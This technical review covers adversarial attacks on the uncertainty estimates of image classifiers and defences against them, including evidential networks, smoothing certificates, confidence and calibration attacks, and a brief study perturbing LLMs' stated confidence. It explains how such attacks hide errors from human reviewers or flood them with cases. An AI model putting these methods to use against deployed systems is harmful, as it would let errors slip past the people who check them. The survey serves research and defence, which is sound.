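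An attack that makes familiar images look unfamiliar causes a system to reject inputs it could have handled, a disruption that Chen and colleagues later counted as a harm. An attack that makes a house number look familiar causes the system to accept it as, say, a truck.

How to interpret an AUC-PR score depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. The standard test sets have 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 house numbers. If the CIFAR-10 images are the positives, random guessing scores 27.8 and the lowest possible score is 15.4. If the house numbers are the positives, those values are 72.2 and 50.8. The preprint's text labels the unfamiliar images (the house numbers) as the positives, but its lowest AUC-PR scores are exactly 15.4, so the CIFAR-10 images must have been the positives in the calculation.

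For the evidential classifier, the scores were as follows:

| Attack limit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 attacked, AUC-PR | 80.3 | 62.4 | 45.4 | 21.7 | 17.9 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10 attacked, AUROC | 88.0 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 24.6 | 15.5 | 4.2 |
| House numbers attacked, AUC-PR | 80.3 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 21.0 |
| House numbers attacked, AUROC | 88.0 | 72.0 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 42.1 | 24.0 |

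At a limit of 0.2 on the CIFAR-10 images, AUROC was close to chance, so the ranking as a whole barely separated the two datasets. The AUC-PR of 45.4 was still well above its own chance level because the most certain images were still disproportionately from CIFAR-10. At 0.5, a random CIFAR-10 image was ranked as more familiar than a random house number only about a quarter of the time. At 4.0, the ranking was almost completely reversed.

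The evidential classifier was more robust when the attacker altered the house-number images, and its score at 0.5 was then uninformative rather than inverted. The prior and distilled networks fell to the minimum of 15.4 under both attacks, with an AUROC below 2%.

The prior network's results deserve less weight because the study seems to have tested a much weaker version of the method. Even without an attack, the network's AUROC for house numbers was only 62.4%, while Malinin and Gales reported 98.2% for theirs in 2019.

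A similar doubt applies to the evidential classifier. Kopetzki and colleagues print a loss for it that contains only the expected squared error, without the penalty on evidence for wrong classes that Sensoy and colleagues had added. If the experiments also omitted the penalty, training did less to reduce the network's evidence for images it could not classify. Some of the results on clean images suggest this. S separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of only 61.2%, compared with 88.0% for differential entropy. After training on MNIST, the AUROC for S on handwritten Japanese characters was 35.9%, so the network usually assigned more evidence to these unfamiliar characters than to digits. Since vacuity is K / S, a threshold on vacuity would have performed just as badly.

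The penalty would be unlikely to rescue the classifier under attack, because it too applies only to the training images.

### Why more evidence helps the attacker

Like the evidential loss, the other three training methods do not control the evidence for slightly altered images of the familiar classes. The distilled network, for instance, is trained to match its ensemble only on the training data.

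The posterior network computes six numbers from the 3,072 values of an image and estimates a probability density over those six numbers. The density cannot be high everywhere, but this protects the network less than it seems to. An attacker can change the frog's pixels so that the six numbers fall where those of trucks usually fall, without producing a natural image of a truck.

The label attack itself also favours evidence. If y is the right class, its predicted probability is α_y / S, and the cross-entropy that the attacker tries to raise is

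−ln(α_y / S) = ln S − ln α_y

The attacker can raise the loss by removing evidence for the right class or by adding evidence for wrong ones. In an evidential classifier, α_y cannot fall below 1. When α_y reaches 1, the loss is ln S, and the attacker can raise it further only by increasing the total evidence.

In the three-class example, the clean image, (28, 1, 1), has a cross-entropy of 0.07. The weak attack, (5, 6, 1), raises it to 0.88, and the strong attack, (1, 28, 1), raises it to 3.40. If PGD has budget left, it will push the output toward something like (1, 98, 1), which has a loss of 4.61 and a vacuity of 0.03, compared with 0.10 for the clean image. An ordinary label attack therefore pushes toward outputs that a threshold on S or vacuity accepts, even though it isn't designed to evade rejection.

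This does not guarantee low predictive entropy, because the attacker gains just as much by splitting the new evidence between two wrong classes. It also does not show how much evidence a real network will produce. On CIFAR-10, the attacks made the evidential classifier only slightly more certain than it was on clean images, but they reduced the uncertainty of the posterior and distilled networks almost to its minimum. The study compared the four models only with one another, not with a standard classifier, so it cannot show whether evidential outputs made overconfident errors more or less common than softmax outputs do.

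### Adversarial training had little effect

As a remedy, Kopetzki and colleagues tried adding attacked inputs to the training data, using label attacks and uncertainty attacks separately. They describe the effect as minor in the published version, and the preprint's figures are consistent with that. The table shows the evidential classifier on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.5.

| Training | Accuracy under label attack | AUC-PR, CIFAR-10 images made to look unfamiliar | AUC-PR, house numbers made to look familiar |
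|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.5 | 21.7 | 34.6 |
| With label attacks | 14.6 | 24.2 | 29.6 |
| With uncertainty attacks | 14.8 | 22.0 | 30.3 |

After training with label attacks, certainty still did not reliably indicate correctness. Differential entropy had an AUC-PR of 13.1, slightly below the chance level of 14.6. The training lowered the prior network's score for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers from 40.1 to 17.0 under the smallest attack on the CIFAR-10 images.

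An accuracy of 14.6% is very low for an adversarially trained network. Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks still classified about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, which allows L2 changes more than three times as large as 0.5. Adversarial training was evidently much less effective in this study than it usually is, so the poor result is weak evidence of how well an evidential network could perform with effective adversarial training.

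### Certificates, including wrong ones

A defence that survives PGD may still fall to a better attack. Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee that covers every attack within a given L2 distance. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. A small shift of the input changes the distribution of the noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. With two classes and noise of standard deviation σ, if a share q of the copies votes for the winner, the result cannot change within a distance of

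R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If 97.7% of the copies agree, R is 2σ. In practice, q is a cautious estimate from a finite number of copies.

In the preprint, Kopetzki and colleagues turned rejection into a vote of this kind. They chose a threshold on differential entropy for each classifier, so that each noisy copy counted as either familiar or unfamiliar. They then counted how many images received a certificate, and whether it was right. For the evidential classifier the results were:

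| Training and σ | CIFAR-10 certified familiar (right) | CIFAR-10 certified unfamiliar (wrong) | House numbers certified unfamiliar (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.1 | 53.2% | 43.0% | 54.9% |
| Ordinary, 0.2 | 58.3% | 37.2% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, 0.5 | 13.1% | 82.8% | 94.3% |
| With noise, 0.1 | 58.9% | 39.5% | 92.9% |
| With noise, 0.2 | 56.6% | 41.4% | 74.4% |
| With noise, 0.5 | 63.9% | 34.2% | 85.6% |

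A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. With ordinary training and σ = 0.1, the smoothed classifier would reject 43% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and no small change to those images could make it accept them. Kopetzki and colleagues consider such cases worse than adversarial examples.

A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable, so a high certification rate on one dataset doesn't show that it can tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Several of the classifiers came close to always giving the same answer. After training with label attacks, the distilled network at σ = 0.5 certified 100% of both the house numbers and the CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar, with an average radius of 1.91 on each dataset. At the same noise level, the ordinarily trained prior network certified every CIFAR-10 image as familiar but no house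 number as unfamiliar.

Training on noisy images mostly prevented these collapses. It gave the evidential classifier the best balance in the table, but more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images still had wrong certificates. Kopetzki and colleagues found no setting in which the classifiers did equally well on both kinds of image.

### Median smoothing

The published study uses a different smoothing method, which works on the uncertainty score itself and needs no threshold. It computes the score for many noisy copies of an input and reports the median. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses this technique to protect a network's choice of noise level, and describes it as an extension of randomized smoothing to regression, which predicts numbers instead of classes.

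The guarantee takes the form of an upper and a lower bound. If an attacker moves the input by less than D in L2 distance, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the scores for the original input:

from the Φ(−D/σ) percentile to the Φ(D/σ) percentile

For D = σ, these are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles, and for D = 2σ the 2nd and 98th. The bounds are narrow when noise barely changes the score, and they widen as the attack limit grows.

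Suppose a system accepts inputs with a smoothed entropy of at most 0.5. If an ordinary photograph has a median of 0.29 and an 84th percentile of 0.45, no attack within σ can get it rejected. Nor can such an attack get an unfamiliar image accepted if its 16th percentile is 0.6. Charpentier points out that earlier certificates of this kind covered only softmax predictions, while median smoothing applies to any uncertainty score, including differential entropy.

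Kopetzki and colleagues report that median smoothing made Dirichlet-based classifiers significantly more robust, while adversarial training had only a minor effect. The 2018 results were an artefact of a weak attack, but this gain cannot be, because the bounds from median smoothing hold for every attack of the permitted size.

However, the guarantee is better suited to uncertainty attacks than to label attacks. In the example, the smoothed entropy of the ordinary photograph is certain to stay below 0.45, so if an attack within the same distance changes the label, the system will accept the wrong answer. The guarantee prevents overconfident errors only if the label is also protected. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) adds uncertainty to the guarantee that randomized smoothing gives for the predicted class.

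Smoothing the label as well considerably reduces accuracy if the network was not trained to handle noise. In the preprint's tests of ordinarily trained evidential classifiers, Kopetzki and colleagues could certify the correct label for 34.3% of CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.1 and for 11.0% at σ = 0.5, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically changes each pixel value by about 25 brightness levels, much more than the attacks it protects against.

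Median smoothing also removes the main practical advantage of Dirichlet-based classifiers, which is needing only one pass through the network. In Charpentier's timings, a posterior network took 89 milliseconds to process 4,096 CIFAR-10 images, while an ensemble of five standard networks took 362 milliseconds. Smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies of each image would increase the posterior network's time to about 89 seconds.

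## 2021 to 2025: attacks aimed at the uncertainty estimate

Every classifier makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs, and systems reject uncertain predictions mainly to catch these. An attacker can get wrong answers accepted by making the classifier more confident in mistakes it already makes. Kopetzki and colleagues had already shown that small changes to an image can raise or lower the uncertainty of Dirichlet-based classifiers. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) attacked the confidence of standard classifiers while leaving every predicted label unchanged. Their attack makes the classifier less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong.

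### Same accuracy, different accepted set

In this invented example, a system accepts predictions with a confidence of at least 0.80.

| Image | Prediction | Confidence before | Outcome before | Confidence after | Outcome after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.96 | accepted | 0.84 | accepted |
| B | right | 0.91 | accepted | 0.74 | rejected |
| C | right | 0.86 | accepted | 0.69 | rejected |
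| D | wrong | 0.71 | rejected | 0.90 | accepted |
| E | wrong | 0.62 | rejected | 0.85 | accepted |

The attack leaves accuracy at 60% but raises the selective risk from zero to two thirds, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal it. Coverage also stays at 60% in this example, but on real data the number of newly accepted predictions need not equal the number newly rejected, and a sudden change in the rejection rate could reveal the attack.

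Galil and El-Yaniv's method, ACE, works like FGSM but uses the gradient of the confidence in the predicted class. It takes a single step that lowers this confidence if the prediction is right and raises it if the prediction is wrong. If the step changes the predicted label, ACE halves the step size and tries again, and after 15 failures it returns the original image. The changes can be very small because the image only has to move past other images in the confidence ranking, without reaching a decision boundary.

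The attacker needs to know which predictions are right, but could use another accurate model to make good guesses. Some attackers would not care whether a prediction is right. In Galil and El-Yaniv's example, an attacker trying to bankrupt a lender could raise the classifier's confidence whenever it approves a loan and lower it whenever it refuses one.

### How far the ranking can be reversed

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They measured the damage by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. If confidence carried no information, AURC would be about the same as the network's ordinary error rate, e. In the worst case, all the errors come first in the ranking. The selective risk is then 100% until coverage reaches e, and e divided by coverage after that, which averages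 to

e · (1 − ln e)

The table gives Galil and El-Yaniv's AURC results as percentages, for an attacker with full access to the network. The worst-case values are calculated from the formula.

| Network | Error rate | AURC, no attack | AURC, ε = 0.0005 | AURC, ε = 0.005 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 26.9 | 55.5 | 58.2 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 22.3 | 6.9 | 29.2 | 55.3 | 55.8 |
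| MobileNetV2 | 28.2 | 9.0 | 37.7 | 62.5 | 63.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9 | 6.7 | 26.1 | 52.2 | 56.6 |
| VGG16 | 26.5 | 8.1 | 36.2 | 57.2 | 61.7 |

At ε = 0.0005, all five confidence rankings were already worse than random. At ε = 0.005, EfficientNet's ranking was almost completely reversed, and nearly all of its 20% most confident predictions were wrong. In the paper's introduction, the share of wrong answers among the most confident predictions is given as about 20%, but an AURC this close to the worst case is possible only if nearly all the errors rank above the correct predictions. An adversarially trained EfficientNet did no better at ε = 0.005.

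These perturbations are tiny. An ε of 0.0005 is about an eighth of a brightness level, so rounding the image to 8 bits would erase the attack. Even at 0.005, or 1.3 levels, the halving reduced the average change for EfficientNet to about 0.65 levels. The results apply to an attacker who controls the exact numbers entering the network, and the attack could have less effect on saved image files.

An attacker without access to the network can compute the changes on other networks. Galil and El-Yaniv used ten copies of ResNet50, trained separately from the network under attack. At ε = 0.005, the attack raised the AURC of the ResNet50 target to 43.7%, but the AURC of the other four targets stayed between 18.5% and 23.7%, still better than random. At ε = 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, all five were worse than random.

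### Attacking without knowing the score

An attack can damage a network's uncertainty estimate without targeting the score the network uses. Galil and El-Yaniv tested dropout networks that measured uncertainty by predictive entropy over 30 runs. One attack targeted this entropy directly, and another ignored the dropout and targeted the ordinary softmax confidence. At ε = 0.005, the softmax attack did more damage, giving MobileNetV2 an AURC of 62.3%, compared with 58.8% for the direct attack.

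The same happened with SelectiveNet, whose extra output learns which inputs to accept. On CIFAR-10, a SelectiveNet based on VGG16 had a selective risk of 0.67% at a coverage of 77.8%. Attacking the extra output raised this risk to 7.72%, and attacking the softmax confidence raised it to 8.29%. The softmax attack got practically every error accepted, since the network misclassified 6.46% of all images and accepting all those errors at this coverage would give a selective risk of 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%.

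This calculation also shows that such attacks can expose only the errors a classifier already makes, which are few if it is accurate. ACE therefore does less damage than the label attacks that Stutz and colleagues ran, but it needs much smaller changes and does not change the classifier's accuracy.

### Hiding errors and flooding reviewers

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, divide attacks on uncertainty into two kinds with a common objective. If U is the uncertainty score and δ is the change to the input x, the attacker looks for the δ within the size limit that minimises

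γ · U(x + δ)

Setting γ = 1 gives an overconfidence attack, which lowers uncertainty, while γ = −1 gives an underconfidence attack, which raises it. ACE uses overconfidence attacks on incorrect predictions and underconfidence attacks on correct ones.

In a system with human reviewers, an overconfidence attack keeps errors from reaching the reviewers. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a crowd-counting tool that reports a low count with high confidence in bad weather, so the police do not check it.

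An underconfidence attack sends human reviewers many cases that the classifier would otherwise have handled correctly. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images a day and sends 5% of them, or 500, to reviewers. If an attacker alters 2,000 of the images so that the system rejects them all, the reviewers receive those 2,000 plus 400 of the other 8,000, almost five times their normal load. They may then have less time for each case, or the operator may loosen the threshold and let more errors through.

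Raising confidence is often harder than lowering it. With two classes, a confidence of 90% corresponds to a logit margin of 2.2. Lowering confidence to 80% means shifting the margin by 0.8, while raising it to 99% means shifting it by 2.4, three times as much. *Calibration Attacks*, by Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, reports a similar asymmetry for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, using an attack that used only the network's outputs. Starting from predictions with about 90% confidence, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by at least ten points and 36.5 to raise it to about 99%. It may therefore be easier to flood reviewers with low-confidence predictions than to hide errors behind high confidence.

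### Dropout and ensembles under overconfidence attacks

Ledda and colleagues tested only overconfidence attacks. They used PGD with 150 steps and limits from 1/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 networks, which measured uncertainty with dropout or with an ensemble of five networks. They compared three ways of lowering the uncertainty:

- reducing the disagreement (variance) between the runs or networks directly
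- pushing all the predictions towards the most likely wrong class, as Carlini and Wagner had done in 2017
- pushing all the predictions towards the class that is already the most likely

The third method, the stabilizing attack, worked best against dropout. It lowered both the variance and the predictive entropy without reducing accuracy. The attack towards a wrong class raised uncertainty as the image approached and crossed the decision boundary, and lowered it only afterwards. An attacker who does not need to cause a new error can avoid this rise in uncertainty.

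They also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned, and attacked the unfamiliar images. Without an attack, all the methods rejected unfamiliar images reasonably well. As the attack changed the images more, the methods began to reject the familiar images first.

Another method, DUQ, gives each class a reference point and measures uncertainty as the distance from an image's internal representation to the nearest one. This makes the attacker's task easier, because moving the representation close to the reference point of a wrong class both changes the label and lowers the uncertainty.

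Ledda and colleagues found that ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested and dropout was generally the most robust. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the variance fell to around 0.000001 for ensembles and 0.0001 for networks trained with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv, by contrast, had found ensembles more resilient than a single network. At ε = 0.0005, the AURC was 26.9% for a single ResNet50 and 13.4% for an ensemble of ten.

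The two findings are compatible because the two studies compared ensembles with different alternatives, and Ledda and colleagues used much larger changes and many more steps. Even in Galil and El-Yaniv's tests, most of the advantage disappeared at ε = 0.005, where the AURC was 55.5% for the single network and 51.1% for the ensemble. Variance alone also does not show how many errors a system would accept, since each method needs its own threshold. An ensemble seems to help against very small changes, but a system should not rely on it against larger ones.

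### Calibration attacks

Some systems use confidence as a probability, for example to weigh a classifier's answer against other evidence. This works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right. Obadinma and colleagues attacked calibration without changing any labels. They tested underconfidence and overconfidence attacks, a "maximum miscalibration" attack with the same aim as ACE, and an attack that moves each confidence towards a random value.

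They measured the damage in two ways. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, giving more weight to fuller bins. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) error avoids bins by going through the predictions in order of confidence and finding the largest gap between the running totals of confidence and correct answers, as a share of all predictions. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was 88.1%:

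| Attack | Average confidence | ECE | KS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| Underconfidence | 46.5% | 0.540 | 0.479 |
| Overconfidence | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 | 0.497 |
| Random confidence | 51.4% | 0.558 | 0.461 |

In theory, the maximum miscalibration attack could raise the ECE further. With accuracy q and K classes, the ECE is highest when every wrong answer has a confidence of 1 and every right answer has a confidence of 1/K. The wrong answers then contribute 1 − q to the ECE and the right ones q(1 − 1/K), for a total of 1 − q/K, or 0.99 in this case. The attacks stayed below this value partly because Obadinma and colleagues limited the number of steps.

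The overconfidence attack is dangerous for a system that rejects uncertain inputs, even though it looks the least harmful by ECE because most of the answers are right. With an average confidence of 99.6%, at most about 4% of the images can have a confidence below 90%. About 12% of the answers were wrong, so a 90% threshold would have accepted most of the wrong answers.

Calibration attacks were often harder to detect than label attacks. Three detectors scored between 90.1 and 100 against ordinary Square Attack on CIFAR-100, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They scored between 52.3 and 78.1 against the overconfidence version of the same attack, but between 88.7 and 96.7 against overconfidence attacks that used PGD.

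### Two defences

Obadinma and colleagues proposed two defences. The first, Calibration Attack Adversarial Training, trains the network on images altered by underconfidence and overconfidence attacks. Under the maximum miscalibration attack on CIFAR-100, it reduced ResNet-50's ECE only from 0.606 to 0.504.

The second, Compression Scaling, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its confidence afterwards. It assumes that an accurate classifier should usually be confident, so it moves low confidences into a narrower, higher range. This reduced the ECE under attack to 0.218 on CIFAR-100 and to 0.065 on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs.

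A lower ECE does not necessarily make rejection safer, however. If Compression Scaling keeps the predictions in the same order, as its description implies, errors that the attack moved to the top of the confidence ranking stay there. The risk–coverage curve then stays the same, and a designer who resets the threshold for the same coverage will accept the same errors. With the old threshold, the system would accept more errors, because the method raises low confidences.

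### Pre-trained models and confidence stated in words

There is less evidence about large pre-trained models. CLIP learns to match images with captions and can classify a photograph by comparing it with written class names. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) argues that adversarial changes leave CLIP's uncertainty systematically miscalibrated. It illustrates this on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and a Carlini–Wagner attack at a perturbation limit of only 1/255. It also proposes further training that calibrates uncertainty as well as labels. Both attacks target the label, so these experiments don't test how CLIP handles an attack aimed at its uncertainty.

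A user can also ask a language model to give a percentage confidence with its answer. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of the answer. The number is useful when a company does not give users access to the model's internal probabilities, but it may not reflect them.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence that language models state in their answers without changing a question's meaning. Their main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now old, on medical questions, questions about common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. They measured stated confidence in four ways, which included asking for it after step-by-step reasoning and averaging it over several answers.

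Across both models and all question sets, attacks using synonyms lowered stated confidence by 5.8 percentage points on average and changed 22.2% of the answers that had been correct. Random edits to words lowered confidence by 7.6 points and changed 42.0% of those answers. Most of the defences Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made matters worse.

The changed answers may matter more than the drop in confidence. When GPT-3.5-turbo reasoned step by step about medical questions, random edits changed 24.0% of its correct answers, while its average stated confidence fell only from 96.6% to 94.8%. That average covers all the questions, so it does not show how confident the model was in the changed answers. These were underconfidence attacks, designed only to lower confidence, so they did not test how often an attacker could make a language model give a wrong answer with high stated confidence.

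## 2024 to 2026: attempts to repair evidential classifiers

The 2021 study showed that an attacker can change how much evidence a classifier outputs. Theorists have since questioned whether training labels contain enough information to teach a network how uncertain it should be, even for unaltered images. In 2025 two groups nevertheless tried to improve evidential classifiers, one by comparing the outputs for several altered copies of each image and the other by changing the training loss.

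### What the labels leave open

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that it is lowest on average when the predicted class probabilities equal the true ones. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends this definition to predictions that are themselves distributions over class probabilities, such as the Dirichlet distribution, and examines whether any loss can meet it.

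A loss computed from labels cannot. Suppose the class probabilities for some kind of image are uncertain and follow a distribution Q. If the network outputs a distribution P, its average loss is

q_1 · L(P, 1) + … + q_K · L(P, K)

where q_k is the mean probability of class k under Q, and L(P, k) is the loss when the label is k. Only the mean of Q appears in this sum. A Q spread evenly over the triangle and a Q concentrated at its centre have the same mean, so the same P minimises the loss in both cases. Training cannot teach the network to output a wide distribution for one and a narrow distribution for the other.

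A fair coin shows what the 2018 evidential loss does instead. Let the network output the parameters (a, a) for heads and tails. Over equal numbers of heads and tails, the average loss is

0.5 + 0.5 / (2a + 1) + λ · (ln a − 1 + 1/a)

The three terms are the prediction error, the variance and the penalty on wrong evidence. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as a grows, so the best output has unlimited evidence. With the penalty at full weight, the loss is lowest when a is about 1.12, where vacuity is 0.89, close to complete uncertainty. The formula does not include the number of tosses, so two tosses, one of each, lead to the same output as two million split equally.

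*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for classification, regression and counts. It concludes that evidential measures of epistemic uncertainty are relative rather than absolute. A vacuity of 0.2 may mean that the network is less certain about one image than about another with a vacuity of 0.1, but it does not correspond to a fixed amount of missing knowledge.

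### A ranking may be enough

A system that rejects uncertain inputs can work without an absolute measure of uncertainty as long as errors score higher than correct answers, because the designer can then choose the threshold from data. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen and colleagues (2024) accept that evidential classifiers can work well on practical tasks, but say that they do so despite measuring uncertainty poorly. In their view, these classifiers are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. They point out that a measure of missing knowledge should vanish with infinite data, but the epistemic uncertainty these classifiers learn does not.

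Research on better rankings continues. *Stop Guessing* (2026), for example, proposes a score based on the gap between the evidence for the target class and the evidence for the other classes, and tests it on rejection and unfamiliar inputs.

The ranking argument is reasonable for ordinary images but does not help against an attacker. Kopetzki and colleagues also tested rankings, and small attacks made the rankings useless or reversed them. Even a measure that was perfectly faithful on clean images would not solve this problem, because it would not determine what the network outputs for slightly altered images.

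### Comparing altered copies of an image

In *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) proposed a repair that needs no retraining. They presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*. They reasoned that a small rotation should not change what an image shows, so if it changes the network's output, that output should be trusted less.

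The method has four steps:

1. Make several copies of the input, each with a transformation that preserves the correct label. Barker and colleagues made five copies, and their transformations included rotations of up to 15 degrees.
2. Run the evidential classifier on each copy, which gives one set of Dirichlet parameters per copy.
3. Compute a conflict score C from these sets.
4. Average the parameters over the copies and multiply them all by exp(−δC), where δ controls the strength of the correction.

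The conflict score combines two measures. Within-class conflict, W, shows how much the parameter for each class varies between copies. For each class, it divides the standard deviation over the copies by the mean, and W is the average of these ratios over all classes. Between-class conflict, B, is high when a single copy strongly supports two classes at once. For every pair of classes in a copy, let m be the smaller parameter and M the larger one, and compute

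d = 2m² / (M · S)

This equals 1 if two classes share all the evidence equally, and it is close to 0 if one of them dominates. The copy's conflict is 1 − exp(−β · sum of d² over all pairs), where β is another setting, and B is the average over the copies. The two measures then combine as

C = B + W − B·W − ½(B − W)²

The last term lowers the score when one kind of conflict is much larger than the other. Barker and colleagues prove that C never falls when B or W rises, but the proof assumes that W is at most 1. That always holds with two copies, but W can reach almost 2 with five. If five copies in a five-class problem each gave 100 units of evidence to a different class, W would be 1.90 and C only about 0.09 (with β = 1), so near-total disagreement would barely reduce the evidence. This probably mattered little in the experiments, most of which had ten classes. With ten classes and five copies,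 W stays below 1 as long as each copy supports only one class.

### Two copies and three outcomes

This invented example uses three classes, two copies, and β = δ = 1. The correct class is class 1.

| Image | First copy | Second copy | W | B | C | Vacuity after averaging | Vacuity after correction | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (28, 1, 1) | (28, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
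| Attack that fools one copy | (28, 1, 1) | (1, 28, 1) | 0.62 | 0.004 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Attack that fools both copies | (1, 28, 1) | (1, 28, 1) | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

In the second row, the averaged parameters are (14.5, 14.5, 1). Averaging alone raises the entropy to 0.82, which is above the earlier threshold of 0.5, so the image is rejected. Vacuity stays at 0.10 because the total evidence is the same. The correction multiplies the parameters by 0.65, which raises vacuity to 0.15 but doesn't change the class probabilities or their entropy.

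The last row has the same scores as the clean image. An attack that produces the same wrong answer on every copy causes no conflict, so the method does not correct that answer.

### How much coverage fell

Barker and colleagues tested the method on six pairs of datasets, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar set. They trained a small network, similar to LeNet, on the familiar set and averaged the results over ten runs. For each pair, they chose the threshold that best separated familiar from unfamiliar validation images. This makes the test easier than real use, where an operator seldom knows in advance what kind of unfamiliar image will arrive.

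The method was compared with posterior networks, the ordinary evidential classifier, four of its variants, and a smoothed version that takes the median uncertainty over 50 noisy copies of each image. The table gives coverage in percent, which should be high for familiar images and low for the rest. The attack is PGD with an L2 limit.

| Familiar / unfamiliar set | Familiar, ordinary | Familiar, conflict-aware | Unfamiliar, ordinary | Unfamiliar, conflict-aware | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, smoothed | Attacked, copies only averaged | Attacked, conflict-aware |
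|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / clothing | 96.6 | 94.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 16.4 | 15.5 |
| MNIST / Japanese characters | 95.4 | 92.4 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 20.9 | 15.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| MNIST / letters | 92.7 | 89.9 | 10.7 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 67.3 | 54.7 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 20.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 63.3 | 53.2 | 17.2 | 9.6 | 14.0 | 7.7 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
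| Flowers / weeds | 63.7 | 47.5 | 8.9 | 1.8 | 13.6 | 11.6 | 6.9 | 1.9 |

The abstract reports relative reductions of up to about 55% for unfamiliar inputs and 90% for attacked ones. On CIFAR-10 with house numbers, coverage of attacked images fell from 20.00% to 1.25%, a 94% relative reduction. On MNIST with clothing, where the ordinary classifier did worst, the method still accepted 15.5% of the attacked images.

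Familiar coverage fell by about three points on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 with house numbers the share of ordinary images rejected rose from a third to 45%. Barker and colleagues' description of the loss as minimal is therefore fair for MNIST but not for the colour photographs. Some of the fall in attacked coverage may reflect this greater strictness, since any classifier accepts fewer attacked images with a tighter threshold. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. In Barker and colleagues' conference slides, the AUROC for separating familiar from attacked images on MNIST with clothing rises from 0.966 to 0.983, which is a real gain but much less striking than the fall in attacked coverage.

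Most of the benefit on MNIST came from averaging the copies. On MNIST with clothing, averaging lowered attacked coverage by 35.8 points, and the conflict correction lowered it by another 0.9. The correction mattered more for flowers, but R-EDL, a simpler variant, did better there. R-EDL adds 0.1 instead of 1 to the evidence for each class and drops the variance term from the loss. It accepted 1.25% of the attacked images and 64.8% of the familiar ones, compared with 1.93% and 47.5% for the conflict-aware method.

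The comparison with smoothing is a weak test of the guarantee that median smoothing can offer. The smoothed classifier used noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, while the attacks in a separate test had L2 sizes of up to 1.0, a hundred times as large. For attacks of that size, the guaranteed bounds on the score are too wide to be useful.

### Which images the attacks changed

The attacked images were almost certainly the unfamiliar ones. Barker and colleagues illustrate the problem with a picture of clothing that the classifier, under attack, treats as a familiar digit. They also report that the ordinary classifier's coverage under attack rose with the attack size, to nearly 70% at 1.0. Coverage on MNIST digits would have started near 97% with no attack, so it could not have risen to 70%.

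The experiment therefore measures how often the system accepts an attacked image that belongs to none of its classes. That rate matters, but the coverage figures do not show how the method handles an attacked digit or photograph that has a correct class, for example, whether an attacker can make it label a 3 as an 8 with high confidence.

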